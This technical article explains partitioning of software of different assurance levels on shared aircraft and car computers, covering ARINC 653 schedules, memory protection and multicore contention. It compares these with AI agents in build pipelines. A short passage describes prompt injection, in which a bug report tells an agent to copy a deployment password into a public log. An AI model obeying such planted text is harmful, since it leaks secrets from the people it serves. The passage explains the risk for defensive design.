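# Separating AI Components from Deterministic Automation in Mixed-Criticality Software

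## Why software of different assurance levels must be kept apart

A mixed-criticality system is a computer system in which components of different assurance levels share resources such as a processor, memory or a network. A component's assurance level is how rigorously its makers developed and verified it, which depends on how much harm its failure could cause. Aircraft and cars are the established examples. Software that applies the brakes may run on the same chip as software that draws the map. Engineers in both industries keep the map software from interfering with the braking software mainly by partitioning, which means giving each component its own resources and protecting them from the other components. Software companies now face a similar task because AI agents, which are language models that choose actions and carry them out through tools, work beside the automated steps that build,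 test, sign and deploy programs or pay invoices. People rely on those steps to behave predictably.

### The loss of Phobos I

Low-assurance software, such as code that handles keystrokes, can ruin a critical function through memory that both use. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA, gives the example of Phobos I, a Soviet probe to Mars. On Rushby's account, a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function, and the spacecraft was lost. A buffer is a stretch of memory for incoming data. If a program writes more into it than it can hold, and nothing stops the write, the excess overwrites whatever is next to it in memory.

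On 29 August 1988, controllers meant to send Phobos 1 a routine command to switch on a gamma-ray instrument. Because of a programming error, the command instead turned off the orientation and stabilisation system, according to NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018), a chronicle of deep-space missions. The solar panels turned away from the Sun, the probe began to lose power, and controllers heard nothing at the next scheduled session on 2 September. *Beyond Earth* does not mention a keyboard buffer, and the account that includes one is probably wrong. The Space Review traces the mistake to a single wrong character in a software upload. It adds that the flight operating system lacked safeguards against such a mistake and that engineers would switch off attitude control only in ground tests. According to jatan.space's *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors*, the flight software still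 held test code that someone should have removed before launch.

The corrected account still involves software of different assurance levels on one computer, because ground-test code remained accessible on the spacecraft in flight. But memory protection alone would not have saved Phobos I, since the fatal command arrived over the radio link intended for commands and nothing on board rejected it. In Rushby's version, data leaks through an unintended path, whereas in NASA's version, bad data arrives through an intended one. These failures need different remedies, and anyone separating an agent from a pipeline has to address both.

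### Assurance levels in aircraft and cars

Aviation authorities judge airborne software by DO-178C (DO-178B when Rushby wrote), a set of guidelines with five levels, A to E. Level A is for software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The level determines how much work is required, with 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D. One Level A objective requires testers to show that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own.

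The equivalent standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, defines four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A further class, QM ("quality management"), covers functions that need only ordinary good practice. Engineers determine the level by rating how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the people involved could keep control. A media player is usually rated QM, while electric power steering is often rated ASIL D.

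A level therefore records effort and evidence. It makes faults less likely, and it does not promise that there are none.

### From separate computers to shared ones

For a long time, aircraft makers needed little extra work to keep functions separate because they used a federated architecture. Each function (autopilot, autothrottle, flight management, displays) has its own computer, and the functions interact little beyond exchanging data, so a fault in one computer has few ways to reach another. This design requires a lot of hardware, especially since makers replicate most of the computers so that each function survives a breakdown. Rushby counts as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large transport aircraft, each of which adds weight, draws power, and needs cooling and maintenance.

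Separate boxes can also create safety problems. Engine thrust and pitch angle affect each other, yet the autothrottle manages thrust, the autopilot manages pitch, and no higher function coordinates them. As a result, the controllers disturb each other, most noticeably in turbulence and wind shear. Fixes for this have left pilots with a complicated set of modes and submodes, which Rushby connects with the mode confusion behind a number of fatal crashes.

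Integrated modular avionics (IMA) puts several functions on one fault-tolerant computer system. Carmakers and robot makers have also moved towards shared hardware. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (Benz, 2026) describes platforms on which time-critical and general tasks share communication, storage and even the processor's internal resources. Sharing removes the barrier that separate hardware provides between functions. A faulty function can monopolise the processor or data bus, overwrite another function's memory, or send commands to its actuators. The affected function can do very little to prevent this, because the fault is in the machine it runs on.

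A designer can respond by developing all the software on the computer to the highest level that any of it requires. This is safe in principle but expensive, and if every line in the autopilot's computer must reach Level A, engineers leave out useful extras such as continuous self-tests or advisory messages to the pilot. The alternative is to partition the software, so that each component needs only the rigour that its own failure would justify. Partitioning still costs money. The FAA's guidance *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) notes that the partitioning software should have at least the highest level of anything it separates. Designers expect that verifying this one small mechanism to Level A will cost less than verifying everything around it to that level.

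Rushby argues that separation is worthwhile because the spread of a design fault in flight software matters, however grave the original fault, and because certification does not rule such faults out. Certification rests on failures being independent. For example, a crew can survive a faulty autothrottle provided the automatic landing system has not failed with it. Certifiers also demand evidence in proportion to the consequences of failure, so faults are most likely to remain in functions with low assurance levels.

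Rushby advises partitions even between functions that are all at Level A. It is much easier to show that a function does its job than to show that it never does anything else, and a brief buffer overflow can cause a neighbouring function to fail while the function that caused it runs normally. An AI agent would fail in a similar way if it completed its task and passed every test but left an altered file behind for the next job.

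### What a partition has to guarantee

Because the hazard comes from shared resources, Rushby's Gold Standard for Partitioning uses a system without them as its benchmark. It requires a partitioned system to provide fault containment equivalent to that of an idealised system in which each partition has its own independent processor and peripherals, and all communication between partitions runs over dedicated lines. The standard covers only the added danger from sharing. If the processor itself breaks, every function on it may fail, and protecting against that requires a second processor.

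The Gold Standard is a good conceptual benchmark for those who build the partitions, but it is less useful to those who write the software inside them, because they cannot run a test on an imaginary machine. Rushby, crediting engineers at the avionics maker Collins, therefore offers an Alternative Gold Standard, under which the behaviour and performance of software in one partition "must be unaffected by the software in ...". With this standard as a contract, a team can develop and certify its function on the real computer while the other partitions are empty or hold simple stand-ins, and expect the same behaviour once they hold real and possibly faulty software.

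The hazards of sharing fall under two headings, and Rushby defines a form of partitioning for each:

- **Spatial partitioning** ensures that software in one partition cannot change another partition's software or private data, whether in memory or in transit, and cannot command its private devices or actuators.
- **Temporal partitioning** ensures that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources. Service here includes the speed of the resource and also the rate, delay, jitter and duration of access to it.

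Interference is an unintended effect of one component on another, and an interference channel is any shared resource or path that lets it pass. Shared memory is an obvious channel, but a bus shared by functions on separate processors is easy to overlook. Operating systems that follow the avionics standard ARINC 653 provide both space and time partitioning. In cars, the corresponding goal is freedom from interference, which under ISO 26262 means that a failure in one element does not cascade into another and violate a safety requirement.

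### Intended channels

The word "unaffected" needs qualifying, because functions in separate partitions are seldom independent. One supplies data or control inputs to another, as when an autopilot receives airspeed readings from outside its partition. Rushby concedes that the Alternative Gold Standard works cleanly only for isolated functions, and that for the rest it has to allow the effects of intended communication while excluding all other effects.

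Separation is hard to define formally when components must still exchange messages. Noninterference, a formal notion from computer security, specifies whether component A can have any effect on component B. It does not distinguish a message that A is supposed to send from corruption of B's private memory, because A affects B in both cases. The distinction can be made by adding a third component, C, to represent the message buffer, then allowing A to affect C and C to affect B while forbidding any direct effect of A on B. Rushby finds this artificial, but it describes fairly well what a designer has to build, which is one narrow, known channel from A to B and no other path.

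Partitioning closes unintended channels between software functions, but it does not protect against bad data sent through intended ones. A flawless partition will deliver a wrong altitude intact and on time. The receiving function must therefore check the data it gets, and Rushby notes that designers can make a function detect and tolerate an erratic source.

Safety engineers also assume, as security engineers do not, that a healthy function won't read data left behind by another. Suppose two functions take turns on a processor and share some scratch memory, each starting afresh and assuming nothing about what the memory holds. This is acceptable for partitioning, but a security engineer would object because information can flow through the leftover data and nobody has established that the second function won't read it. Trusting healthy components is reasonable among avionics functions but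 poorly suited to software that acts on text written by strangers.

### Pipelines, runners, agents and prompt injection

A pipeline is an automated sequence of steps that turns a change in source code into deployed software. Programmers call this practice CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment. Typically, the pipeline fetches the code, compiles it, runs the tests, signs the result with a cryptographic key and installs it on servers. Some of these are trusted steps, meaning deterministic steps whose results others rely on without rechecking them. Signing is the clearest case, because a customer's computer verifies the signature and installs the program without anyone inspecting its contents. Enterprise workflows, such as matching an invoice to an order and releasing the payment, are also automated sequences that include trusted steps.

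A runner is the physical or virtual machine that executes pipeline jobs, and it corresponds to the shared flight computer. Jobs on the same runner may share a disk, a network connection, a cache of downloaded packages and sometimes passwords. Unless someone wipes the runner between jobs, anything one job leaves there is available to later jobs.

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model generates its next request from the whole exchange so far. In a pipeline, an agent might repair a failing test, update a library or review a developer's change.

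Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text, and nothing comparable to memory protection keeps them apart. For example, an attacker might file a bug report that tells the agent to copy the deployment password into a public log. Because the agent's job is to read bug reports, the attack arrives through a normal input channel, as the fatal command to Phobos I did.

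### Deterministic, repeatable, correct, trusted

People often contrast agents with "deterministic" automation, using the word to mean several things at once. The FAA, taking its wording from the avionics guidance DO-297, defines determinism as an "ability to produce a predictable outcome generally based on the preceding operations and data", where the outcome "occurs in a specific period of time with repeatability". Timing is part of the definition, so a step that always gives the right answer but sometimes takes an hour does not qualify. Determinism also depends on the hardware, and the FAA warns that interference between processor cores can make safety-critical software behave non-deterministically.

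Repeatability is a narrower property, meaning that the same input gives the same output on every run. A step is correct if it does what it was supposed to do, and trusted if people use its result without checking it. A payment script can be deterministic, repeatable and trusted but still incorrect, for example because it always rounds tax down when the law requires rounding to the nearest cent.

Language models usually fail at repeatability first, for two reasons. One is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score z for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probability of token i is

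p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, controls the spread. As T approaches zero nearly all the probability goes to the highest score, and at a setting of zero the software simply takes that token.

Even then the output can vary, because computer arithmetic rounds. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds up the numbers for each request. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the output may then differ. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published this explanation in September 2025 and proposed using arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size,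 though these run more slowly. In avionics terms, the shared batch is an interference channel, through which other customers' requests can change one customer's result.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two runs of the same survey on the same model gave different selections 13% of the time on average across eight models, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The survey asked about outlook, where answers have more room to vary than they do for a failing test, so these rates should not carry over directly to pipeline work.

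There is better evidence for tasks with a right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on every repeat, and reached 100% when one correct answer in several attempts was enough. The models were able to answer the questions but did so inconsistently. The questions are harder for models than a random sample would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little when an agent edits code. Still, a pipeline may run the same step thousands of times. At 97% accuracy,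 a thousand runs produce about thirty wrong results, and if the next step is a trusted one, nobody is checking for them.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is how little a model's choices vary across separate runs of the same prompt, from perturbation stability, which is how little they vary when someone changes details of the prompt that should be irrelevant. Removing all randomness, with temperature zero and batch-independent arithmetic, would make sampling stability perfect but might leave perturbation stability as poor as before. The sentence planted in the bug report is also a hostile change to the input. If a perfectly repeatable model follows it once, the model will follow it every time it receives the same input, so an attacker with access to the same model and prompt can refine the attack in private until it works.

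## Dividing memory and processor time on an aircraft computer

On a computer with one processor core, only one program runs at any moment. Partitioning it means controlling what the running program can access and when it must stop. Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools to avionics makers, describes this as challenging but "largely a solved problem". Partitioning is much harder when several cores run at once and compete for the same memory.

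### The configuration table

The system integrator is the company or team that puts functions from different suppliers onto one computer. Krodel (2004), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a study for the FAA, describes how the integrator records the division of the machine in a configuration table. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Assign each function to a partition.
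2. Give each partition fixed regions of memory for its code and data.
3. Give each partition fixed time slots in a schedule that repeats for as long as the computer runs.
4. Declare the ports through which partitions may exchange messages, and which port connects to which.
5. Assign devices, such as sensors and actuators, to the partitions that may use them.
6. Choose a response to each kind of fault.

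The operating system applies the table at start-up, and the memory protection should not change once the applications are running. Krodel similarly advises that safety-critical programs inside a partition claim all their memory during initialisation. If a program keeps claiming and releasing memory, the free space breaks into fragments, and the time needed to find a large enough one becomes unpredictable.

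### Memory protection

The memory management unit (MMU) is a circuit that checks every memory access a program makes. Its tables list the memory regions the current partition can access and whether it may read, write or execute in each. If a program attempts a write that the tables don't allow, the MMU blocks it and passes control to the operating system.

A faulty program could defeat this protection by editing the tables, so processors have at least two modes of operation, user and supervisor. A program can change the MMU's tables, adjust the timer or halt the processor only in supervisor mode. Applications run in user mode, and only the kernel, the core of the operating system, needs supervisor mode. Krodel warns integrators who reuse older software that a program that once had a computer to itself may contain an instruction that works only in supervisor mode, perhaps on a path that tests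 rarely reach. In a partition that instruction makes the program fail, so someone has to search the machine code for such instructions beforehand.

The kernel also switches between partitions. A running program keeps its working values in registers, which are small storage cells inside the processor. At the end of a slot, the kernel copies these values into memory reserved for that partition, loads the next partition's saved values, and sets the MMU to that partition's permissions. The suspended program later resumes where it left off and can detect the interruption only by checking a clock. If a partition always finishes its work within its slot, the kernel can instead restart it from a standard state each time, which saves some copying. In both cases, the kernel's designers need an exact description of every register, but Rushby warns that processor manuals often contain errors and omissions.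 He cites a list of 102 bugs reported by 1995 in versions of Intel's 80x86 processors.

A small kernel is easier to verify. Rushby favours a kernel that does little beyond partitioning, with each partition containing its own copy of any other operating-system services it needs. A critical function can then use a minimal set of services while a less critical function in another partition runs on something close to a commercial operating system. Krodel reports that the US National Security Agency limited the code that isolates partitions to 4,000 lines in systems seeking the highest security certification, because the effort of formal analysis grows disproportionately with code size.

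Designers can also simplify the MMU's part by calculating the complete memory layout and MMU settings when they build the software, as Cheptsov and Khoroshilov (2023) do in *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS*. Many avionics operating systems instead build their memory tables on the aircraft computer, and some rebuild them while applications run. With the settings calculated in advance, the kernel only has to load a finished list at each switch. This leaves fewer possible states to verify, and the list can be stored in read-only memory, where a stray write cannot damage it. The drawback is that some layouts will not fit the hardware. One low-end processor discussed in the paper has 16 entries for memory regions. The kernel and one partition need at least four for their code and data, leaving 12 for everything else, which the researchers found sufficient in practice.

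### Devices and direct memory access

Most processors communicate with devices by reading and writing special memory addresses, so the MMU can restrict a device to one partition the same way it restricts memory. Two partitions can safely read the same sensor, but if both can send commands to a device, a fault in one may make the device unusable for the other. Rushby recommends putting such a device under a separate management partition that checks each command. He says that on the Clementine spacecraft, a software fault sent garbage over an unchecked bus, and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit.

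Disks and network interfaces often use direct memory access (DMA), in which the device copies large blocks of data to and from memory. On some machines these transfers bypass the MMU, so a program that gives the device a wrong address can overwrite another partition. Rushby suggests cutting or hard-wiring some of the device's address lines so that it can reach only its owner's memory. DMA can also break temporal partitioning. As Rapita Systems explains, a transfer that one partition starts near the end of its slot may continue into the next slot and slow the next partition's access to memory. The operating system has to prevent this as well.

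### Software fault isolation

Software fault isolation protects memory without an MMU by checking the program itself. A tool examines each machine-code instruction that reads, writes or jumps. If the address is known in advance, the tool approves or rejects it. If the program calculates the address as it runs, the tool inserts extra instructions that check it just before use. Rushby cites a reported slowdown of 4%.

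His main argument against the method is the cost of certification, because every program needs its own analysis, whereas engineers can design and certify an MMU-based kernel once and then run any number of programs on it. Good automated tools would weaken this argument, since engineers could certify the tools once instead. Even without them, the method suits a computer with one critical function and a few optional extras, because engineers can add checks to the extras and leave the critical program unchanged.

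A second concern is cosmic radiation, which can flip a bit in an address after the tool has approved it. Rushby shows that this adds little risk. Let p be the probability that a flip hits a given function, and q the probability that a function hit in this way then damages some other function. If n other functions of similar size share the processor, the chance that one of them does such damage is about npq, and the function of interest is the victim in one case out of n. Its total risk is therefore

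p + npq/n = p(1 + q)

If q is 1%, sharing the processor raises the risk by 1%, however many functions there are. An MMU may be more exposed, because a single flipped bit in its tables can repeatedly misdirect a partition's accesses. Krodel describes an aircraft project whose engineers had to work around this problem because their PowerPC processor had no parity check on the registers that translate addresses.

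### A 100-millisecond schedule

ARINC 653 is the avionics industry's standard for the interface between applications and a partitioned operating system. Under it, partitions take turns in fixed time slots within a major frame, and the frame repeats. An illustrative frame of 100 milliseconds (ms) might look like this:

| Time (ms) | Running |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Level A function |
| 20–50 | Level C function |
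| 50–70 | Level A function |
| 70–90 | Level D function |
| 90–100 | Spare |

The Level A function starts every 50 ms and gets 40% of the processor. It never waits more than 30 ms for its next slot. The schedule is fixed, so if a signal for the Level A function arrives at 21 ms, the function cannot respond until 50 ms, even if the Level C function is idle.

Suppose the Level D function enters an endless loop at 75 ms. The kernel set a timer when it started the slot, and at 90 ms the timer interrupts the processor and returns control to the kernel. The looping program cannot prevent this because it runs in user mode, where it has no access to the timer. The kernel saves the program's registers, the spare time passes, and at 100 ms the Level A function starts on schedule. At 170 ms the Level D function resumes its loop and wastes another 20 ms, but the aircraft loses no other function.

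ARINC 653 also requires health monitoring, the part of the operating system that detects faults and responds as the integrator's table specifies. It can record an error, restart a task, or restart or stop a whole partition. Krodel notes that when a partition handles an error, it uses time from the slot in which the error occurred. The Level D function's recovery therefore does not use up the Level A function's time.

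The outcome could be different under plain priority scheduling, in which the processor always runs the highest-priority task that is ready. A common rule, rate-monotonic scheduling, gives the highest priority to the task that runs most often. Under simplifying assumptions, every task meets its deadline if the tasks together use no more than about 69% of the processor, or more for some combinations of rates. But priority under this rule does not depend on assurance level. In this example the Level A function runs every 50 ms and the Level D function every 100 ms, so the Level A function would interrupt the loop and keep running. The Level C function also runs every 100 ms, so it would have the same priority as the Level D function and might never run again. If the Level D function had to run every 25 ms, it would have priority over both of the others, and its loop would stop them from running.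 The 69% guarantee would not help, because it assumes that no task runs longer than its declared time.

Ranking tasks by importance solves only part of the problem. If the Level D function got stuck in a loop while holding a lock on a shared resource, the Level A function would wait indefinitely for that lock. In a milder, related fault called priority inversion, a medium-priority task keeps a low-priority task from running and releasing a lock that a high-priority task needs. Priority inversion caused communication breakdowns between the Mars Pathfinder lander and its rover in 1997.

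Rushby considers priority scheduling with quotas as a compromise. The kernel stops running a partition once it has used its quota, say 20% of the time in a cycle. A faulty partition could still do harm by using its quota in many short bursts, because each switch takes time. The kernel should therefore count that time against the quota of the partition that causes the switch. Designers can also give each partition fixed time slots and let it schedule its own tasks by priority within them.

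### Ports and messages

Partitions exchange data through ports. A sampling port holds only the latest value, which suits readings such as airspeed. A queuing port holds a limited number of messages in order, which suits commands that the receiver must not miss. A program sends each message to its own port without naming a recipient, and the integrator's table determines where the message goes. A program therefore cannot open a connection that the integrator has not declared.

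With a fixed schedule, a partition that sends a request to another should carry on with its work and check for a reply in a later slot, rather than stop and wait. If the Level A function sent the Level D function a request at 5 ms, the Level D function could not work on it before 70 ms, and the Level A function could not read the reply before 100 ms. If the Level D function were stuck in a loop, the Level A function would never receive a reply.

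Messages may therefore be old when the receiver reads them. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz under which the sender attaches an expiry time to each value. Suppose engine oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%. An exact reading then remains good for half a second. The sender is best placed to calculate the expiry time because it has the information about the sensor and the physical process.

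### Interference through the cache and interrupts

Even when every time slot starts and ends on schedule, one partition can slow another through the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. In Krodel's example, four partitions each have 25 ms of a 100 ms frame. The first three use little data, so the fourth finds most of its own data still in the cache and finishes on time. Then the third partition changes its mode of operation and fills the cache with its own data. The fourth has to fetch nearly everything from slower main memory and may miss its deadline.

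Turning the cache off makes timing predictable but slows every partition. The integrator can instead allow extra time in each slot for refilling the cache, or have the kernel empty the cache at each switch so that each partition starts from the same state. In the schedule above, the Level C function runs just before the Level A function. Engineers should therefore measure the Level A function's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on that hardware, starting with a cache that is empty or holds nothing the function can use.

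Interrupts are signals that devices send when they need the processor to respond, and each one takes a little processor time from whichever partition is running. A faulty device that sends them constantly could take a lot of that time. ARINC 653 therefore recommends that a partition check its devices during its own time slots. Where interrupts are unavoidable, the kernel should block them until the partition that owns the device is running.

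### The assurance level of the partitioning software

A fault in the partitioning software can affect every partition, so that software needs at least the highest assurance level of any function it protects. If engineers developed the kernel in this example only to Level D, a mistake in its switching code could let the Level D function write to the Level A function's memory, however carefully the Level A function had been developed.

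A safety mechanism outside the kernel may not compensate for a flaw inside it. The Magellan spacecraft had a watchdog timer, which resets a computer unless the software regularly signals that it is still working. Because of a kernel flaw, a program became stuck in a loop that did nothing except send that signal, so the watchdog never reset the computer.

The requirement extends beyond the kernel to the health-monitoring code, according to Krodel. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also applies it to configuration data in its guidance *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), which requires the data to have the same level as the component that uses it. A tool that writes the table also needs scrutiny if nothing later in the process would catch its errors. For a Level A component, EASA puts such a tool in the strictest of five qualification classes. A tool that could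 miss an error but not introduce one may fall into the least strict class. Krodel recommends checking the finished memory tables against the configuration with separate software, so that one programming mistake cannot both create an error and hide it.

### Why conformance to ARINC 653 is not enough

EASA defines robust partitioning as keeping functions isolated in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors. An operating system can conform to ARINC 653 without achieving this. Rapita Systems quotes a warning from the standard: "It must not be construed that compliance to ARINC 653 assures robust partitioning."

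ARINC 653 describes the services an operating system must offer and leaves most of the implementation to the system's developers. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov list questions that the robust-partitioning requirements leave open, such as how to verify that partitions' memory is separate and how long a memory access may take. Two operating systems could offer identical ports and time slots while only one stops a DMA transfer at the end of a slot. Applications would run on both, and a test of the interface would not reveal the difference. The evidence for robust partitioning therefore has to come from the particular kernel, processor and configuration.

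### DO-297 and separate verification

DO-297, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2005, sets out how to gather that evidence when several companies contribute to one computer. Europe uses the same guidance under the name ED-124. It divides the work into tasks and suggests who should do each:

- The platform supplier develops the hardware, the operating system and the partitioning, and documents the conditions under which they work as promised.
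- Each application supplier states what resources its software needs and shows that the software respects those conditions.
- The integrator checks that all the applications together stay within the platform's limits and that the configuration gives each one what it asked for.
- The aircraft maker installs the computer and tests it with the rest of the aircraft.

Further tasks cover changing and reusing components. The main benefit is that an integrator need not retest every application on the complete system. If the partitioning is robust, adding an application does not invalidate earlier verification of the others, a property that DO-297 calls composability. Suppose the supplier of the Level D function releases a new version. If the integrator confirms that it fits the same memory, ports and 20 ms slot, the integrator does not need to retest the other two functions. If it needs 25 ms, the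 integrator can extend its slot into the spare time. The new table needs verification, but the Level A function still starts at 0 and 50 ms, so its supplier does not need to retest it.

Authorities can also accept the evidence in stages, before the whole system exists, but they differ on the legal form this takes. DO-297 provides for letters of acceptance for individual components. EASA says its legal system does not allow these letters, so it gives formal credit only through an equipment authorisation. Whoever seeks approval for the aircraft installation remains responsible for showing that the parts work together. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft circular meant to replace guidance from 2013, also accepts DO-297 and follows EASA's text closely.

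### Measurements on an open research platform

Independent researchers have trouble checking these mechanisms because the leading ARINC 653 operating systems are expensive and their makers do not publish the code. Open alternatives include POK and its offshoot JetOS, but Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes consider them complex and hard to debug. They are instead adapting ucx-os, a very small open-source kernel (*Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel*, 2026).

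They compared partitions on the adapted kernel with ordinary tasks on the original, taking 200 timings in each experiment. Starting a partition took 7.90 ms on average, against 6.51 ms for a task. Once running, a simple program that requested its own identifier from the operating system took 20.43 ms in a partition and 20.50 ms as a task, so partition management added no measurable delay after start-up. These figures come from a processor emulated on a laptop, so they are a poor guide to timing on an aircraft computer.

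The timings also leave out the time-consuming repeated switching that a 100 ms frame requires, because Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet built time partitioning, ports between partitions or health monitoring. For memory, they assigned separate address ranges to the kernel and two partitions and confirmed that code and data appeared where they should, which shows that well-behaved programs stay apart. They report no test in which one partition tried to write into the other's range, so they have not shown that the system can contain a faulty program.

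## Finding and limiting contention between processor cores

A fixed schedule protects timing on a single core because the running partition has the memory almost to itself. On a chip with several cores, partitions run at the same time. Suppose the Level A function from the 100-millisecond schedule runs on one core from 0 to 20 ms while the Level D function runs on another. The kernel still starts and stops both on time, but the cores share memory, and when both try to access it at once, one has to wait. The Level A function can therefore get less work done in its 20 ms than it would if it ran alone.

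Contention can cause long delays. *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Jean and colleagues, 2017), a study by the avionics maker Thales for the FAA, reports tests of two programs on a four-core Freescale P5040 while the other cores stressed the same memory controller. A short program that only loads data from memory took up to three times as long as it did alone, and a piece of cockpit software took nearly four times as long. If every core slowed down that much, the four together would do about as much work as one. The study also cites a slowdown of 20 times on an eight-core chip from the same series. Avionics makers have to treat such delays as a malfunction, although chip makers regard them as a performance bottleneck.

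### A task that misses its window

An invented example shows how slower memory leads to a missed deadline. A task takes 4.0 ms when it runs alone, and its window is 6 ms. It makes 20,000 memory accesses at 60 nanoseconds (ns) each, which take 1.2 ms, and spends the other 2.8 ms computing. If the processor waits for every access, the running time is

T = 2.8 ms + 20,000 × t

where t is the average time per access.

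| Condition | Time per access | Time on memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 ns | 1.2 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Other cores unrestricted | 240 ns | 4.8 ms | 7.6 ms |
| Other cores regulated | 140 ns | 2.8 ms | 5.6 ms |

Regulation here means limiting how often the other cores may use the memory. The task's limit is 160 ns per access, so regulation leaves a margin of only 20 ns. The calculation also assumes that the number of accesses stays the same. If other cores push the task's data out of a shared cache, the task has to use main memory more often, and 3,000 extra accesses at 140 ns would bring the total to 6.02 ms. Regulating memory traffic would then not be enough without protecting the cache as well.

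### Where cores get in each other's way

Each core usually has a small private cache, and the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. When the shared cache is full, loading new data pushes out older data, whichever program it belongs to. On a single core, another partition can push out a critical task's data only during that partition's own time slot, but with several cores this can happen continuously while the critical task is running.

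Requests that the cache cannot answer go to the memory controller, which serves all the cores. Main memory consists of banks, and each bank keeps one row of data open at a time. Reading from the open row is quick, but reading from another row is slower because the bank must close the open row first. Two programs that use different rows of one bank therefore slow each other down even if they share no data. The controller's rules also make access times vary. Jean, Mutuel and Soulat (2020) explain in *Assurance of Multicore Processors* that a controller may serve a burst of requests early because the row is already open, or hold the burst back so that other cores are not left waiting.

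The interconnect carries requests between the cores, the memory and the devices. It contains queues, and an arbiter at each one chooses which request goes next. The FAA warns that this arbitration can make data arrive at irregular times and change the order in which the chip carries out requests. Heavy traffic from external data buses can also overload the interconnect. Some arbitration rules, such as fixed priority, set no upper limit on how long a request may wait. Manufacturers often keep the interconnect's design secret, so avionics engineers may not know which rule their chip uses.

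The cores also share an interrupt controller, and one core can interrupt another. Mutuel and colleagues suggest that a core accept interrupts from other cores only when it expects them.

Devices share an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which checks and translates the address in each direct memory access, much as the MMU does for programs. They also share its cache of recent translations, so one device's transfers can delay another's.

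Power control is another channel. Many chips save energy by lowering the clock speed or switching off cores, and the FAA notes that this may be undesirable for cores running safety-critical software. Heat can have a similar effect, since a busy core warms the whole chip, which may slow down to cool off. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robot controllers, includes thermal headroom among the resources that control and vision software compete for.

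### Interference generators and cache colouring

An interference generator is a program that puts a heavy load on a shared resource so that engineers can measure how much another program slows down. Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *SP-IMPact*, present a generator whose user sets the number of cores, the size of the memory buffer and whether the generator reads, writes or does both. They ran it on a Xilinx ZCU104 board, which has four Arm Cortex-A53 cores and a shared cache of 1 MiB. They used the Bao hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one computer, each in its own virtual machine. It gave one core to Linux, which ran benchmark programs typical of cars, and the other three to the generator.

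When the generator wrote continuously to a buffer as large as the shared cache, one benchmark slowed from 4.37 ms to 9.83 ms, a factor of 2.25. The researchers then tried cache colouring, which divides a shared cache between virtual machines without special hardware.

Colouring works because certain bits of a memory address determine where the cache stores the data. Some of those bits belong to the page number, and the hypervisor controls which pages of memory each virtual machine gets. Pages with the same value in those bits have the same "colour" and compete for the same part of the cache. If the hypervisor gives two virtual machines pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

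With four of the eight available colours reserved for Linux, the slowdown fell from 2.25 to 1.80 times, which removed about a third of the extra time. Much of the rest probably came from the interconnect and main memory, which this kind of colouring leaves shared. Colouring also slows programs by giving each one a smaller cache. With no interference, the same benchmark took 1.45 times as long with two colours as with the whole cache, and 1.18 times as long with five.

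### Bandwidth reservation

Bandwidth reservation limits how many memory accesses a core or virtual machine can make in a given period. On each core, a hardware counter counts the accesses and a timer marks the periods. If a core uses up its budget early, the counter triggers an interrupt and the hypervisor idles the core until the next period, when the timer restores the budget.

Most earlier versions set budgets for individual cores, often inside the Linux kernel, so they could not regulate other operating systems. Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *H-MBR*, built the mechanism into Bao and set budgets for whole virtual machines. They used the same board and a similar arrangement, with Linux on one core and a program on the other three that wrote constantly to memory. Without regulation, the most sensitive benchmark took up to 2.3 times as long as it did alone. They then regulated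 only the three interfering cores:

| Accesses allowed | Period | Average accesses per µs | Benchmark time relative to running alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 µs | 0.1 | Close to 1 |
| 50 | 10 µs | 5 | Close to 1 |
| 100 | 10 µs | 10 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 1 µs | 100 | 1.78 |
| 10,000 | 10 µs | 1,000 | Up to 2.3 |

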